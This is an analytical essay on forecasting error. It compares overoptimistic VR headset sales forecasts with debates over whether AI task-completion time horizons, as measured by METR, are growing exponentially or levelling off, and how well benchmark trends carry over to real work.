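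Goldman's price forecast was about right. Its middle scenario implied an average of $360 per headset, and Meta's cheapest model cost $300 in 2024. Nearly all of the error was in the number of buyers. Meta (2026) reported that its VR and AR division, Reality Labs, had revenue of only $2.2 billion in 2025 from hardware, software and content combined. Meta sells most of the world's headsets, so the headset market was almost certainly far below the $15 billion in Goldman's slowest scenario.

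Software is harder to judge because the estimates cover different things. The $0.9 billion in the table is Omdia's estimate of spending on VR content. IDC's much broader figure, which covers apps, services and related technology, was nearly $12 billion for 2025, according to ICTbusiness' *AR/VR Headsets and Smart Glasses Sales to Grow 39 Percent in 2025*. That figure would fall between Goldman's slow and middle scenarios.

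The 10.1 million headsets that IDC counted in 2016 were also a poor starting point for a trend line. Many were holders that strapped a phone in front of the eyes, a type that IDC (2017) put at nearly 60% of shipments in 2017. If the share was similar the year before, companies shipped only about 4 million headsets with their own screens in 2016. That is still more than Deloitte expected, so Deloitte was right to call VR a niche but underestimated its size that year.

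IDC later repeated the mistake over shorter spans. After a record 2021, IDC's *AR/VR Headset Shipments Grew Dramatically in 2021* predicted 46.9% growth in 2022 and more than 50 million headsets a year by 2026. Shipments fell 20.9% in 2022, according to IDC's *Global Shipments of AR/VR Headsets Decline Sharply in 2022* (2023). Two weeks after that report, IDC's *Slower Growth for AR/VR Headset Shipments in 2023* (2023) predicted a 14% rise for the year, but shipments fell 23.5%. IDC (2024) then predicted 44.2% growth for 2024, but shipments grew 10%, according to IDC's *Growth Expected to Pause for AR/VR Headsets* (2025).

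IDC's analysts made the opposite mistake to the solar power forecasters and kept predicting that growth was about to take off.

### The Bass model

Forecasters often estimate the spread of a new product with an equation that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969:

new buyers = (p + q·N/M) × (M − N)

M is the number of people who will ever buy the product, and N is the number who have bought it so far, so the second bracket is the number still to buy. The first bracket is the chance that each of them will buy this year. It starts at p, the chance that someone buys without influence from other owners, and rises by up to q as more people own the product and others imitate them. Total sales follow an S-curve that levels off at M.

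Multiplying out the brackets shows why early sales say so little about M:

new buyers = pM + (q − p)N − qN²/M

While N is small, the last term is close to zero, and early sales depend on the product pM and the difference q − p. A small market of eager buyers can have the same pM as a huge market of reluctant ones, so a forecaster can't use early sales to tell them apart.

In the example below, one product will eventually reach 50 million people, perhaps committed gamers, with p = 0.04 and q = 0.5. The other will reach 500 million, with p = 0.004 and q = 0.4.

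| Year | New buyers, M = 50 million | New buyers, M = 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 million | 2.0 million |
| 2 | 2.9 million | 2.8 million |
| 3 | 4.0 million | 3.9 million |
| 4 | 5.3 million | 5.4 million |
| 6 | 7.2 million | 10.1 million |
| 8 | 5.9 million | 18.3 million |
| 10 | 2.5 million | 30.5 million |

Sales of the two products differ by less than 4% in each of the first four years, but in year 10 the second product sells twelve times as many units as the first. Even with perfect sales data from those four years, a forecaster could justify assuming either market size, and the forecast would depend on which one they chose.

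Goldman's analysts had almost no sales data in January 2016. When data is that scarce, forecasters usually take p and q from an earlier product and estimate M by judgment. Goldman plotted its scenarios beside the early shipments of smartphones and tablets, and assumed that headsets would spread far more slowly than either, which looked cautious. The bank also estimated how many people would use headsets for each purpose, including 216 million for video games, 95 million for live events and 32 million for shopping. Whether or not the analysts used Bass's equation, these estimates served as M, and there was too little sales data to confirm them.

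The Bass model also counts each buyer only once, whereas headset shipments include replacements. And it treats M as fixed, although a lighter or cheaper headset could appeal to people who would never have bought the old one.

### Better headsets, fewer users

By the manufacturers' specifications, headsets improved a great deal after 2016.

| Headset | Year | Pixels per eye | Weight | Launch price | Tracking |
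|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oculus Rift | 2016 | 1.3 million | 470 g | $599, plus a powerful PC | Separate sensor on the desk |
| Meta Quest 2 | 2020 | 3.5 million | 503 g | $299 | Cameras on the headset |
| Meta Quest 3 | 2023 | 4.6 million | 515 g | $499 | Cameras on the headset |
| Apple Vision Pro | 2024 | 11.7 million | 600–650 g, plus a battery | $3,499 | Cameras, including for eyes and hands |

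In 2020, the Quest 2 offered nearly three times the Rift's resolution at half the price and did not need a PC. It was no lighter, partly because it contained its own computer and battery.

The number of people using headsets stopped growing. Omdia's *VR industry braces for setback* estimated that 23.6 million headsets were in active use in 2023, about as many as the year before. The figure fell to 21.9 million in 2024, even though consumers bought another 6.9 million that year, according to Display Daily. About 8.6 million headsets must therefore have fallen out of use in 2024, more than a third of the number in use at the start of the year.

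Some of the 8.6 million headsets broke, and some owners bought a newer model. The turnover alone doesn't prove that owners lost interest, because people replace phones about as quickly. But phone owners almost always buy another phone. Omdia mainly blamed the decline on how few of the more than 20 million people who had bought a Quest 2 since 2020 upgraded.

### Why people stopped using them

Motion sickness is the best-known complaint. It can occur when the eyes see movement that the inner ear does not sense, for example when someone sitting on a sofa drives a virtual racing car. A lag between turning the head and seeing the view change also makes people ill. Faster displays and better tracking reduced this lag but could not remove the conflict between eye and ear. Many developers let players jump from place to place instead of walking, but this does not suit every game. It is hard to say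 how many sales motion sickness prevented, because people who feel sick during a demonstration and don't buy a headset are missing from the data on owners.

Comfort probably matters too, since half a kilogram is a lot to wear on the face. IDC's analysts describe a move from "bulky headsets" towards glasses, and sales fit that description. But the glasses do different things and often cost less, so their success is only weak evidence that weight held headsets back.

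There is better evidence for a shortage of things to do in virtual reality. In Goldman's middle scenario, games made up only a third of software revenue, and the rest came from uses such as healthcare, engineering, concerts and house-hunting. *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category* (Ubrani and Llamas, 2026) reported that demand for headsets had instead narrowed towards gaming by 2026. Omdia thought that even gamers had few new must-play titles. The research firm Counterpoint attributed a 12% fall in shipments in 2024 to weak demand, hardware limitations and too little compelling content (Display Daily, *Global VR Market Declines for a Third Straight Year*). These explanations come from analysts, not from experiments that changed one factor at a time.

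Developers had good reason to hold back. Omdia's estimate of $904 million in content spending works out at about $41 a year for each active headset. A big-budget console game can cost $200 million to make, so that spending would cover only a handful. With few good games, fewer people buy headsets, which makes the next game harder to fund. Meta tried to break this cycle by paying for games itself, but it has since closed several of its VR studios, including Sanzaru Games and Twisted Pixel, according to Particle's *Meta Reallocates Reality Labs Spend to AI Glasses, Trims VR Investment*.

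Cheap early headsets may also have hurt VR. In 2017, IDC's Jitesh Ubrani warned that a disappointing first try on a low-cost headset could put people off the technology. Headsets that held a phone made up most of the market then, but they soon disappeared.

### Meta and Apple cut back

Weak sales left no money to develop a better Concorde, but Meta could afford to keep funding VR for years despite weak sales. Its Reality Labs division lost $19.2 billion in 2025, nearly nine dollars for every dollar of revenue, and $83.6 billion from 2020 to 2025, according to Outlook Respawn. It lost another $4.03 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), $4.6 billion in the second (TechSpot, *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026*, 2026) and $4.13 billion in the third (Output Lag, *Meta Quest headset sales are down*, 2026). Its losses from 2020 through the third quarter of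 2026 total about $96 billion.

Meta spent much of this money on AR research and smart glasses, so the total overstates its spending on VR. Still, a lack of investment can't explain why VR stalled. Meta's hardware improved, but this did not lead to regular use.

Meta is now spending less on Reality Labs. Fortune reported a 10% cut to the division's workforce of roughly 15,000. In October 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would release new VR devices only after "major breakthroughs" and would put AI first. Meta expects the division's losses to fall to about $15 billion in 2027.

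Apple does not publish sales of the Vision Pro. IDC estimated Apple's share of shipments in 2024 at 5.2%, which implies a little under 400,000 headsets. By September 2026, staff at some Apple stores felt lucky to sell one a month, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in IT之家's *消息称苹果Vision Pro市场遇冷* (2026). Apple reportedly laid off at least 60 people from its Vision group that summer (MacRumors, *Apple Reportedly Lays Off 60 Vision Products Group Employees*, 2026). Mendes's *Component development for cheaper Apple Vision Pro reportedly scrapped* (2026) reported in July that Samsung had also stopped developing a component for a rumoured cheaper model.

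Omdia and IDC both report that headset shipments are falling, but their latest totals, which include display glasses, moved in opposite directions. Omdia's total fell 38.7% in the first half of 2026, to 1.9 million, according to ICTbusiness' *XR Headwear Shipments Fell 39 Percent in 1H26*. IDC's total grew 5.1% in the second quarter, according to its *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools*, because a 79.8% rise in display glasses outweighed a 22.3% fall in mixed-reality headsets, which combine VR with a camera view of the room.

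IDC also tracks a wider category that includes smart glasses without a display, such as sunglasses with a camera and a voice assistant. That category grew 44.4% in 2025. These glasses now outsell everything else in it, but they don't do what the headsets Goldman forecast were supposed to do, so their sales aren't evidence that VR was only late.

### A delay or a plateau

Some people in the industry think VR is only late. Zuckerberg still expects it to lead to everyday glasses that combine digital images with the real world, according to GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3*. AppleInsider's *Apple Vision Pro has a bright future says Apple CEO Ternus* (2026) reported that Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, thinks the Vision Pro is finding more users and is in its earliest days. Adoption of a technology can fall for years and then recover. The share of American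 households with a telephone dropped by about a quarter in the early 1930s, but nearly all eventually had one.

Headset sales would probably have fallen recently even if people liked the headsets as much as before, so the fall is weaker evidence of a plateau than it looks. Sales peaked in 2021 and 2022, during the pandemic, when people were stuck at home. Meta raised Quest prices in April 2026 because memory chips had become more expensive, and it has not announced a new Quest.

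But forecasters keep postponing the predicted recovery, which lets them avoid concluding that the market has plateaued. In December 2023 Omdia expected sales to pick up from 2026. By June 2026 it expected growth to return in 2028, and only if Apple released a more affordable Vision Pro around then, according to Communications Today. IDC's *AR/VR Market Rebounds with 18.1% Growth in Latest Quarter* (2025) predicted that shipments would grow 87% in 2026. A year later IDC had cut this forecast to 9.5% and expected shipments of mixed-reality headsets to fall 27.2%.

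Data on use would show better than shipments whether consumer VR is only delayed or has reached a plateau. If it is delayed, a larger share of buyers should still be using their headsets after a year with each new model, and more buyers should be first-time owners. Spending per active headset should also rise without subsidies from Meta. At a plateau, most sales would be replacements, and a cheaper model would raise sales briefly at launch without adding active users. Omdia's figures for 2024 look more like a plateau. The $300 Quest 3S went on sale that autumn and did not significantly increase Meta's headset sales, though the figures cover only its first few months.

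Meta's next device will test how much comfort matters. Its VR Glasses, due in spring 2027, weigh about 100 grams, a fifth as much as a Quest 3, because the computer is a separate unit connected by a cable. They will cost $1,300, so low sales would not show that comfort is unimportant. But if their owners soon stop using them too, weight was probably not the main thing holding VR back.

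## Whether AI capability is growing exponentially or levelling off

Aircraft speed and headset sales have obvious units, but AI capability does not. Most tests report the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly, which has to level off at 100 even if models keep getting better. To tell whether progress is exponential, forecasters needed a scale with no upper limit. Many now use one that METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced in 2025.

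### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them as they try to finish each task as quickly as they can. The easiest tasks only require looking up a fact, while harder ones involve writing software or debugging a complex system. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, an average taken on a logarithmic scale. If too few people succeed, it uses an expert's estimate instead.

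AI models then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program scores the results. For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the probability p of completing a task of length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a β of 1. It would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon would be half an hour. The formula is again a logistic function, but of task length instead of calendar time, so using it doesn't assume that progress will level off.

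The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line by regression. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures only the difficulty of tasks, and that models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours, as people often assume. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

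### The doubling time since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Exponential growth fitted the data much better than linear growth, and also better than hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. They noticed that growth seemed to speed up in 2024, but they had only a few models to judge from.

In January 2026 METR revised its test, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. The revision increased the total from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours. METR then measured 14 of the models again.

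| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row changed so little partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models. The choice of tasks noticeably changed the other rows. The revision cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which alone made progress since 2023 look faster. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties and considers them an improvement. The choice of tasks alone therefore makes a doubling time from this chart uncertain by something like 20%.

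The speed-up since 2024 is larger than that, and it appears outside METR's chart too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three measures of capability but not on a fourth, which tests models without external tools. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. These subjects therefore suit reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for correct solutions. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

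*METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the January revision, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning would by then take up a sizable share of the computing budget. Presumably, AI companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it used a small share of the budget, but once it uses a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

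For METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on a wider set of tasks, some far longer and more open-ended than before. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did less well on tasks that required judgment. This does not settle whether progress has slowed as predicted, because growth with a longer doubling time is still exponential.

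### A forecast that looked too low within weeks

The difference between a doubling time of seven months and one of three or four may sound like a technicality, but it quickly comes to dominate a forecast. At the end of November 2025 the longest horizon on METR's chart was about five hours. Thirteen months later, at the end of 2026, it would be

5 hours × 2^(13/d)

where d is the doubling time in months. Each of the values below was a reasonable choice at the time.

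| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | 18 hours |
| 3.9 months | 2024 to early 2025 | 51 hours |
| 3.5 months | 2025 only | 66 hours |

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra had to choose between these rates in January 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts extending the long-run trend to a little under 20 hours, then adjusting slightly upward for a possible speed-up. Cotra's median was 24 hours, which corresponds to a doubling time of 5.7 months, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

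In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its horizon at 14.5 hours, then corrected this to about 12 in March after finding a mistake in its calculations. A model had reached half the median forecast for the end of the year with ten months to go. Cotra, who had since joined METR, concluded that the forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year.

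Cotra traces the error to a rule of thumb, "two doublings a year", based on the whole record since 2019. Extrapolating from only the previous year would have worked better, but doing so is risky in general, as the unusually fast progress of chips in the late 1990s showed.

The estimate of 12 hours is also less precise than the story makes it sound. Its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest measured horizon when Cotra made the forecast, had an estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes on the revised tasks, so the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 would mean no progress since Opus 4.5. Two and a half months of growth from there would give 6.8 hours at a seven-month doubling time and 8.7 hours at 3.5 months. Both are well inside the interval, so this one measurement could not tell the slow trend from the fast one. (The two models attempted many of the same tasks,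 so the ranking of one above the other is more reliable than the intervals suggest.)

The results on individual tasks are easier to interpret. The test contained 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six tries, and four every time. Because the model failed so few tasks, METR had little basis for estimating the limit of its abilities. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The older tasks therefore could not have shown whether any model had reached Cotra's 24 hours, let alone 100.

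### The Wharton S-curve

A few days after Opus 4.6 appeared, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a curve that levels off fits METR's data at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, and estimated that the inflection point had fallen on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

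METR had also considered an S-curve but rejected it, reasoning that growth showed no sign of slowing and that small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. Ge and colleagues report that METR's own fit put the inflection point far in the future. The two teams' dates differ widely despite coming from largely the same measurements, as one would expect when fitting S-curves to early data.

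The Wharton result was not unreasonable given the models it included. On METR's original tasks, the leading models of 2025 looked like this:

| Model | Released in 2025 | Horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 56 minutes | |
| o3 | 16 April | 94 minutes | 2.2 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 138 minutes | 6.7 months |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November | 173 minutes | 10.5 months |
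| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 289 minutes | (released five days later) |

The Wharton data end with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and progress does seem to slow up to that point. When Opus 4.5 is included, the slowdown disappears, and the doubling time from the top of the table to the bottom is 3.8 months. METR had published its estimate for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, about seven weeks before the paper came out.

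A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for the Wharton curve was 6 June. METR's measurements on either side of that date are 94 minutes for o3 and 109 minutes for Grok 4, which came out in July. If the curve passed between them, its ceiling was between 188 and 218 minutes, or roughly 3.1 to 3.6 hours. The fit was not exact, so this estimate could be off by some minutes, but not by hours.

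Opus 4.5, at 4.8 hours, was already above the paper's ceiling, although its uncertainty interval included values below it. Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, was more than three times the ceiling. Part of that gap comes from METR's change of tasks, which had raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to at most 5.6 hours, still less than half the estimate for Opus 4.6. Astral Codex Ten puts the paper first in a list of S-curves that people announced too early, ahead of the solar power forecasts.

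#### What the fit minimized

The choice of units contributed to the result. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for old and new models. The Wharton S-curve minimizes the squared error in minutes, so the newest models have most of the influence on the fit.

If a curve gives GPT-4 twice its measured horizon of 5.4 minutes, the error is 5.4 minutes, or 29 when squared. If the curve is 10% too high for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the error is 17.3 minutes, or 299 when squared. The 10% error therefore counts about ten times as much in the fit as the twofold error. On a logarithmic scale, the twofold error would count about 50 times as much as the 10% error.

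Old models can therefore be far from the curve without affecting its score much. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 3.1 to 3.6 hours, the Wharton inflection date and a value of 173 minutes in November 2025 gives GPT-4 a horizon of less than half a minute, but METR measured more than five minutes. The S-curve thus fits 2025 well but earlier years badly. This may be acceptable to a forecaster who thinks only the latest models matter, but the curve is then based on about half a dozen points.

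Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because METR never tried to minimize errors in minutes. They also tested the curves on the same data they used to fit them. A flexible curve nearly always does well on that test, so a low error is weak evidence that it will predict the next model's performance.

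#### Two S-curves multiplied together

The paper's other model has more theory behind it. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base term represents what a model learns from ordinary training on large amounts of data, and the reasoning term represents what it gains from reasoning training. The reasoning term is zero for models without that training. Each term follows its own S-curve over time, scaled by γ₁ and γ₂. Ge and colleagues estimate that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and that reasoning ability would pass its own in June 2026. On this account, reasoning became the main source of progress just as base ability was flattening, and the chart looked exponential because one S-curve had followed another. It also implies that progress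 would stop without another breakthrough on the same scale.

The two-part model deserves more attention than the simple S-curve because it includes a cause and can also explain the acceleration since 2024. The percentage growth rate of a single S-curve can only fall, but a new ability that starts from nothing can raise the growth rate of the total for a while. Each of Burg and Ausubel's waves temporarily sped up the growth of chip density in this way.

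Its numbers have not held up much better. The two-part model gives almost the same horizons as METR's seven-month trend until July 2026 and then flattens. Extending that trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of about six hours in July. In the model, reasoning can at most double after its inflection point, so if base ability had already levelled off, the horizon could not rise above about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 reached that level in February, five months before the plateau was due to begin. A version with a later inflection point for reasoning, or with a third ability, would still fit the data, and the chart doesn't show which new abilities are coming.

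Ge and colleagues wrote that their aim was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth". They did not present either of their models as a forecast, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their curves are a poor guide to 2026, but their point about fragility still holds. Their S-curve fitted the data closely and was then wrong about the next AI model. An exponential that fits just as closely could fail the same way in a later year.

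### Checking METR's measurements

All these arguments depend on METR's horizons, which are statistical estimates, not direct measurements. Two reanalyses in late 2026 tested how much the trend depends on the way METR calculates the horizons.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from results on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the time the task takes humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with length overall, but hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A modest improvement can therefore take a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement, even though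 both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by fitting it to four-fifths of the task families at a time and predicting the results on the rest. It did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 of their accuracy measures. The estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

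Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they do not challenge the exponential growth. They calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these abilities almost coincided with the points on METR's chart. This matters because the horizons of leading models crossed the flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, and the trend line would be weaker evidence if the growth in those years was partly an illusion.

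The flat stretch matters more for predicting future progress. The tasks in the data take people up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty changes with length beyond that. If difficulty barely rises between 100 and 1,000 hours, time horizons could rise sharply with little improvement in the models. If it rises steeply, the curve would bend downwards even while the models kept improving at the usual pace.

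METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may be based on a few attempts or a guess. The other reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, tested how much this uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

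The two results differ because the scale is logarithmic. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the whole line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. A 2.3-fold error could put the true horizon of Opus 4.6 anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. It would also shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by 1.2 doublings. That is about four months at the recent pace and eight months at the old one, which is a small error for a forecast several years ahead.

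ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that grows with the length of the task, which would change the chart's slope. METR may have given the hardest tasks to its best people, who would have finished them sooner than a typical professional. The long tasks would then seem shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. Growth could also be slower than the chart shows, because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January revision and relied on estimates for the others, which could be too long.

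Even a large error of that kind would not remove the trend. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the estimated horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to about 12 hours, doubling every 4.5 months. If the estimates for the long tasks were double what they should be, so that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was six hours, the doubling time would be 5.2 months.

### Exponential on which scale

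Whether growth is exponential also depends on the unit. Suppose the horizon of the imaginary model from earlier, which has a β of 1, quadruples three times, from 15 minutes to 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours. Its success rate on one-hour tasks then rises from 20% to 50%, 80% and 94%. The horizon is growing exponentially while the success rate is levelling off, though both describe the same improvement. The logarithm of the horizon rises by an equal amount at every step, so its plot is a straight line.

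Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that there is no special reason to treat any one of these scales as the right one. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but no measure of AI capability has equal steps in this sense. If so, "exponential" and "hitting a wall" both partly describe the scale. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is an example, since a tenfold increase there means less than it does elsewhere.

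This objection is correct, but it has less force against the narrower claim that models can do software tasks of a certain length, and that the length doubles every few months. Length here means human working time, which matters in practice because employers pay for it. The claim is therefore informative even if task length doesn't measure capability in a deeper sense, but it doesn't show that AI is becoming "exponentially smarter".

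Human time may also become a worse unit as tasks get longer. METR tries to use tasks that nobody could easily split up, and would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. Cotra doubts that many tasks lasting a month or a year are indivisible. Most large software projects look more like a collection of jobs lasting a few weeks each. If so, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might handle far longer projects by dividing them among copies of itself, and its measured horizon could suddenly grow much faster than any past trend. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because splitting up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long a task would take a large team instead of one person.

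### What the data favour so far

For software tasks that a computer can check, the evidence favours growth that is at least exponential. The doubling time has become shorter since 2019, and the reanalyses left it almost unchanged. The S-curves fitted to the data in early 2026 put the ceiling at or below levels that models had reached by February. It is less clear whether growth will stay faster than it was before 2024. The faster rate comes from two or three years of data, which largely coincide with the spread of reasoning models, so it could be a temporary speed-up within a slower long-run trend.

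A plateau in the near future is still possible. For example, horizons could follow an S-curve from 12 hours in February 2026 towards a ceiling of 120 hours, or three working weeks, with an initial doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Date | Exponential growth | S-curve, ceiling 120 hours |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| November 2026 | 68 hours | 46 hours |
| November 2027 | 684 hours | 104 hours |

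In February the ceiling would have been slowing growth by only 10%, half the effect of METR's change of tasks. By November the two curves would have differed by a factor of 1.5. The top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was more than five times its central estimate, so that gap would be very hard to detect from a single model. Longer tasks should make the measurements more precise, but METR would need time to build them and to find people who can spend weeks on each one. With a ceiling of 1,200 hours, the curves would not differ by that much until the autumn of 2027.

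## Whether AI test trends carry over to real work

The length of software tasks that AI models can complete has grown exponentially, at least for tasks that a computer can check. Employers care about how much useful work the models do, which doesn't have to grow along with task length. Similarly, VR headsets kept improving after their number of users had stopped growing.

### Why tests favour tasks that a computer can check

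The newsletter Understanding AI describes the tasks in most AI tests, including METR's, as well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Such tasks make a test cheap to run and its scores hard to dispute. In an ordinary job, instructions are often vague, colleagues know background that isn't written down, and it can take months to find out whether a decision was right.

Developers train models on checkable tasks for much the same reason. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a new research direction, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Tests therefore mostly measure the kind of work that training improves fastest, and a company that only wants a better coding product will also get better test scores.

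*How to game the METR plot* criticizes METR's chart because, when the post appeared, only 14 of METR's tasks were of the length that mattered for leading models. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering, which OpenAI had openly targeted in training its Codex coding models.

METR has seen the same split in the work that agents do for AI companies. According to its *June 2026 progress report*, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to verify, as in rewriting an existing program or looking for security holes. They are significantly weaker at work that requires strategic judgment.

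### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

In September 2026 OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, which includes data on how its researchers use AI agents. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether the agent succeeded at each task a researcher gave it, and groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would take. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain.

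OpenAI updated the figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared 80% time horizons extrapolated from tests with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Those in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, were 111 and 114 times as high as the internal figures.

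The internal figures come from OpenAI's November report and from the document Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam derived the test figures less directly, by converting a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into a METR horizon. The ECI combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. A conversion like this takes the relationship between index scores and measured horizons in older models and applies it to newer ones.

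For the strongest model on September 1, the conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The lower ratios of 33 and 41 come from comparing each company's figure with the test-based horizon of the models it was drawn from. If the internal horizons are the same in both comparisons, the test-based horizon for those models is a little over six hours. The choice of model alone therefore changes the ratio about fourfold.

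Both 6 hours and 26.7 hours are estimates, not measurements, and the larger figure is well above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable results. Some of the gap between them may come from an error in the conversion. If so, the models would be worse at tests than the index suggests, and still worse at real work than at tests.

METR's and OpenAI's task lengths may also not be directly comparable. METR times hired professionals, whereas OpenAI estimates how long its researchers' own tasks would take. Someone who already knows the code can often do in twenty minutes what would take a newcomer two hours. If OpenAI's estimates assume such familiarity, the same task would count as much shorter on its scale than on METR's.

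#### A large gap, but a smaller difference in growth

Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. As a rough check, the table applies METR's formula from the previous section to the published success rates. The calculation assumes that every task's length is the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 for the longer).

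| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

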